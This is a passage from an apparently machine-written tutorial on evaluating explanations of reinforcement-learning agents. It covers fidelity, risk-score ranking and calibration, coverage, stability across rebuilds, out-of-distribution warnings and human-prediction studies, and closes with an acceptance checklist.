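| High | 100 | 20, or 20% (13–29%) | 2, or 2% (0.6–7.0%) |

Overall fidelity is 95.9%, with 41 disagreements in total, and would be the same if the disagreements were spread evenly over the bands. But the high band contains a tenth of the states and nearly half of the disagreements, so a reader who relies on the student there will be wrong one time in five. The score therefore helps predict copying errors.

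The score shows no sign of predicting danger. Watching only the high-band states would have warned a supervisor of two of the 20 collisions, no more than watching 100 states picked at random. Twelve collisions followed states that the model had marked as low risk. The score here tracks only the student's errors in copying the agent, which are different from errors in acting. A display that called the score "risk of accident" would mislead an operator, while "the student may be wrong here" would be accurate.

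A standard measure of ranking is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. Take one random state with a disagreement and one without. The AUC is the chance that the state with the disagreement has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. If all states within a band count as tied, the AUC for disagreements is

$$\frac{20\times 879 + 15\times 594 + \tfrac12(20\times 80 + 15\times 285 + 6\times 594)}{41\times 959} \approx 0.79.$$

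In the low and middle bands, 879 states had no disagreement. The same calculation for collisions gives exactly 0.5.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. If the model reports probabilities, the designer also needs to check their *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if disagreements occur in about 20% of the states to which it gives a 20% chance of disagreement. One summary is the expected calibration error,

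$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \hat p_b - p_b\rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of states in band $b$ out of $n$ in total, $\hat p_b$ is the average predicted probability and $p_b$ is the observed rate. The *Brier score* is sensitive to both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened, which counts as 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Three possible sets of predictions for the delivery robot show how the measures differ:

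| Predicted chance of disagreement (low, middle, high) | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 40% | 0.79 | 4.1 points | 0.0410 |
| 4.1% in every band | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0393 |
| 1%, 5%, 20% | 0.79 | 0 | 0.0362 |

A model that gives every state the same 4.1% has no calibration error but is useless as a warning. The model with doubled probabilities ranks the states well, but its Brier score is worse than the constant model's. Halving its probabilities would correct them. The designer should confirm the correction on fresh runs, because the halving factor came from this test.

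The Backbone Extract Tree may need such a correction. With two actions and two Bones for each, no action at a node can have a probability above 0.88. If the designer reads one minus an action's probability as the chance that the student disagrees with its teacher, that chance will be at least 12% in every state, even in a band where the two disagree only 1% of the time.

The high band had two collisions in only 100 states, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 7%. The high band could therefore still be three times as dangerous as the low one. The result does rule out a link as strong as the one with disagreements, which were 20 times as frequent in the high band as in the low one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 2% to 4%, the designer would need about 1,100 states in each band.

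All these ranges also assume that the states are independent, but neighbouring states in a run are not. One crash puts up to 20 recorded states within 20 steps of a collision, so all 20 "collisions" in the table could come from the same crash. The designer can avoid this by taking one state from each run. If there are too few runs for that, the designer can repeatedly draw a random set of whole runs, allowing repeats, and see how much the recalculated table varies.

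The right check depends on which risk the model is meant to estimate. A score for how often the student miscopies should be compared with the frequency of disagreements, a failure probability with the frequency of collisions, and a CVaR estimate with the average return in the worst runs. The designer can't check a failure probability under the safest policy by watching the agent, because it depends on what a different policy could achieve. Instead, the designer has to let that policy take control in a sample of states and count how often it fails.

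### Do the representatives cover the agent's behaviour?

A few prototypes or Bones can describe each of their own neighbourhoods well and leave out much of what the agent does. A simple measure of coverage is the share of held-out states that lie within a distance $\rho$ of some representative:

$$C(\rho) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{s : \min_k d(s,b_k)\le \rho\}\bigr|,$$

where $b_k$ are the representatives. A large enough $\rho$ would always give 100%, so the designer needs a reason for choosing it. One defensible choice is the distance within which the teacher gives 95% of pairs of recorded states the same action.

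Random selection is a good baseline. If five Bones cover 80% of the held-out states and five recorded states picked at random cover 78%, the clustering adds little.

Coverage also depends on what the designer counts. A single prototype of lane cleaning could cover 93% of the vacuum cleaner's time but no complete outing, because every outing ends with docking. The designer should therefore report the share of time covered, the share of outings with every stage covered, and the share of known failures with a representative nearby. Low coverage of failures may be acceptable in a summary of typical behaviour, provided readers don't use it to look for danger.

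### Would another build give the same explanation?

If the explanation changes when k-means starts from different points, the designer can't attribute its details to the agent. To test this, the designer can rebuild the model several times, first with new starting points and then also with new runs of the same teacher.

The *adjusted Rand index* compares two groupings of the same states. It counts the pairs of states that both builds put together and corrects for chance:

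$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\text{shared pairs} - \text{shared pairs expected by chance}}{\text{largest possible number} - \text{shared pairs expected by chance}}.$$

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. For the five points on a line, one start led k-means to the clusters {−4, −2, 0} and {1.5, 2.5}, while the best clusters were {−4, −2} and {0, 1.5, 2.5}. Each grouping puts four of the ten possible pairs together, and two of those pairs are the same in both. The number expected by chance is $4\times 4/10 = 1.6$, so the index is $(2-1.6)/(4-1.6) \approx 0.17$. Only one point changed clusters, but that point is a fifth of the data.

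Comparing the warnings from different builds is a more direct way to check the risk score. If two builds each put 100 states in the high band and have only 60 in common, 40 of every 100 warnings depend on which build the designer kept. Averaging the scores over several builds would make the warnings more stable, but then no single tree would show where a score came from.

Stability doesn't prove that the explanation is right. Every build might make the same mistake, such as using battery charge when the teacher responds to the minutes since leaving the dock. Only runs in which charge doesn't fall with time in the usual way, such as outings with an old battery, can expose that mistake.

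### What happens in unfamiliar states?

Those outings are also a good test of whether the model detects states unlike its data, because they combine familiar values of charge and time in new ways. A designer can create similar tests by leaving one kind of situation, such as all outings in one room, out of the records used to build the model.

The designer then sets a limit on the unfamiliarity score so that, for example, 5% of familiar states cause a warning, and counts how many withheld states also cause one. The model fails if it gives withheld states ordinary scores, or if it chooses an action in them with high confidence and no warning. Warning about every new state, including many that the agent handles well, is a milder fault, because operators will start to ignore the warnings.

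A test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar states can make the warnings look much more reliable than they will be in use. Suppose the model detects 90% of unfamiliar states and gives false alarms in 5% of familiar ones. In an evenly split test, about 95% of its warnings are correct. If only 1% of states in use are unfamiliar, 10,000 states will produce 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the warnings are correct.

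### Can a person follow it?

A simulatable model, in Glanois and colleagues' sense, has to be small enough for a person to work through. The designer can start by counting all the nodes, rules or prototypes, but should then count how many a reader needs for the task at hand. A reader can explain one decision in a tree by following a single path, but may need every branch to find all the conditions under which the robot brakes.

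Studies with people are expensive, and researchers have no agreed definition of an interpretable policy. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning By Distilling Policies Into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and Radji, 2025) therefore looks for ways to measure simulatability without human studies. Such measures can rule out models that are obviously too large, but they can't show that a person understands the rest.

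Qian and colleagues tested readability with 50 people. Each participant saw states from Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded how long participants took and how often they were right, and after four trials asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

In this design, an answer counts as correct if it matches the tree's action, even if the network would act differently. If people follow the tree correctly 90% of the time and the tree matches the network in 95.9% of states, they will correctly predict the network in roughly $0.9\times 0.959 = 86\%$ of states, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. People must also see the same tree whose fidelity the designer measured, because a simplified drawing of a deeper tree may have much lower fidelity.

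### Do explanations help people predict the agent?

The most useful test with people asks them to predict what the agent will do in new situations, including some in which it fails. A user study by Kenny and colleagues compared PW-Net with standard interpretability methods and with networks that gave no explanation. People with PW-Net did better at the task, and their trust depended more closely on whether the agent deserved it. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* cites this study as evidence that hand-picked prototypes help people predict both successes and failures.

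The comparison with other explanations makes PW-Net's result more convincing. Vamshi and Yang later tested whether automatic prototypes help people predict if a car will drive safely, but they compared the prototypes only with no explanation. Any extra pictures might have made people look more carefully. A dummy explanation, such as prototypes from another agent, would help rule this out.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, September 2026) reports road tests of the Concept-Wrapper Network, which bases a car's decisions on concepts such as "close to cyclist". MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes one case from a private track. The car always stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner had detected the cyclist. The explanations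 showed that it had not, and that its chosen path would have led to a collision. An emergency braking system was stopping the car at short range.

A test of full runs would have counted each of those stops as a success. With the explanation, the safety driver could slow down or take over earlier, and an engineer would know what to repair. MIT News reports that explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour in larger online studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds that a study of 99 people also found improvements during surprising events, but that nobody has established whether the system reduces crashes.

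Written explanations can also help people predict what an agent will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, participants watched part of an agent's run and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the paper's method as in the three comparison conditions, one of which had no explanation. Quadrupling the odds would, for example, raise accuracy from 50% to 80%. The method's explanations did not differ significantly from those written by human experts, though this does not prove that the two are equally good.

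An explanation of a situation can reveal what the agent does in it, so a new situation is a stricter test. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used this test for questions about why a team of agents had not done a task. People saw a map with the failed task and an explanation of which conditions the agents had not met, then made predictions on a second map. Overall, the new explanations improved people's answers and received higher ratings than the baseline.

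Other studies found no benefit from at least part of an explanation. For example, xSRL's risk estimates did not help people choose the safer agent. For image classifiers, *This Looks Like Those* (2023) compared two kinds of prototype explanation. People who saw ProtoPNet's prototypes were right 51.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. With ProtoConcepts, which shows several pictures for each prototype, they were right 62.1% of the time, a significant improvement. This result may not apply to PW-Net, which compares whole states of an agent instead of parts of photographs. Still, a designer could easily show several matching states for each prototype and test whether that helps.

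### Why liking an explanation is weak evidence

People can judge whether an explanation is clear and agrees with what they already believe, but usually not whether it is true of the agent, which requires knowing how the agent decides. For example, the safety driver's own theory about the cyclist was clear and plausible but wrong.

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (2024) compared decision trees, programs and two kinds of text as explanations of how a self-driving car behaves on a highway. Participants watched a one-minute video of the car and made four predictions about what it would do. They found the text significantly more usable, but their predictions were better with a decision tree.

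*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gives a smaller example. Its tool, ASQ-IT, lets people search for videos of particular behaviour, and users mostly reported a positive experience. After watching two videos, two of its eight users correctly guessed what triggered the agent's behaviour, compared with four of the five people who used HIGHLIGHTS clips. With such small groups, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. ASQ-IT was more useful for checking a guess, as four of the five users who had the right idea at some point confirmed it. The two tools may therefore be better for different stages of the work, which an overall satisfaction rating would not show.

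Higher trust is not necessarily better either. Suppose people judge ten safe scenes and ten unsafe ones. Without an explanation, they call seven of each kind safe, so they are right about seven safe scenes and three unsafe ones. With an explanation, they call nine of each kind safe. They trust the agent more, but they still get ten of the 20 scenes right and now miss nine dangers instead of seven.

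*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) measures satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately from whether people can identify the cause of a failure, which makes it possible to check whether the measures are correlated. The study's hypothesis was that explanations would raise trust, but after a failure, a good explanation might rightly lower it.

Ratings are still worth collecting, since people won't use an explanation they find confusing. They should come after the predictions, so that the designer can compare the confidence of people who predicted correctly with that of people who didn't.

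### An acceptance checklist

The designer should write down what the explanation is for and set the pass marks before seeing any results. The explanation is ready for that use if the answer to each relevant question is yes:

1. Does the student clearly beat a constant answer on new runs, for each important action as well as on average?
2. If it will act or make forecasts, does it still match the teacher in the states it reaches by itself?
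3. Over full runs from the same starting points, are its returns and failures close enough to the teacher's, or good enough for it to take over?
4. Does the risk score rank the outcome named on its label, with enough independent cases in the highest band?
5. If the score is a probability, does it match the observed rates?
6. Do the representatives cover the stages of a run, and the failures if readers will look for danger?
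7. Do repeated builds give similar groups and warnings?
8. Does the model warn about withheld situations without too many false alarms at realistic rates?
9. Can its intended readers predict the agent in new states, including failures, better than people without the explanation?
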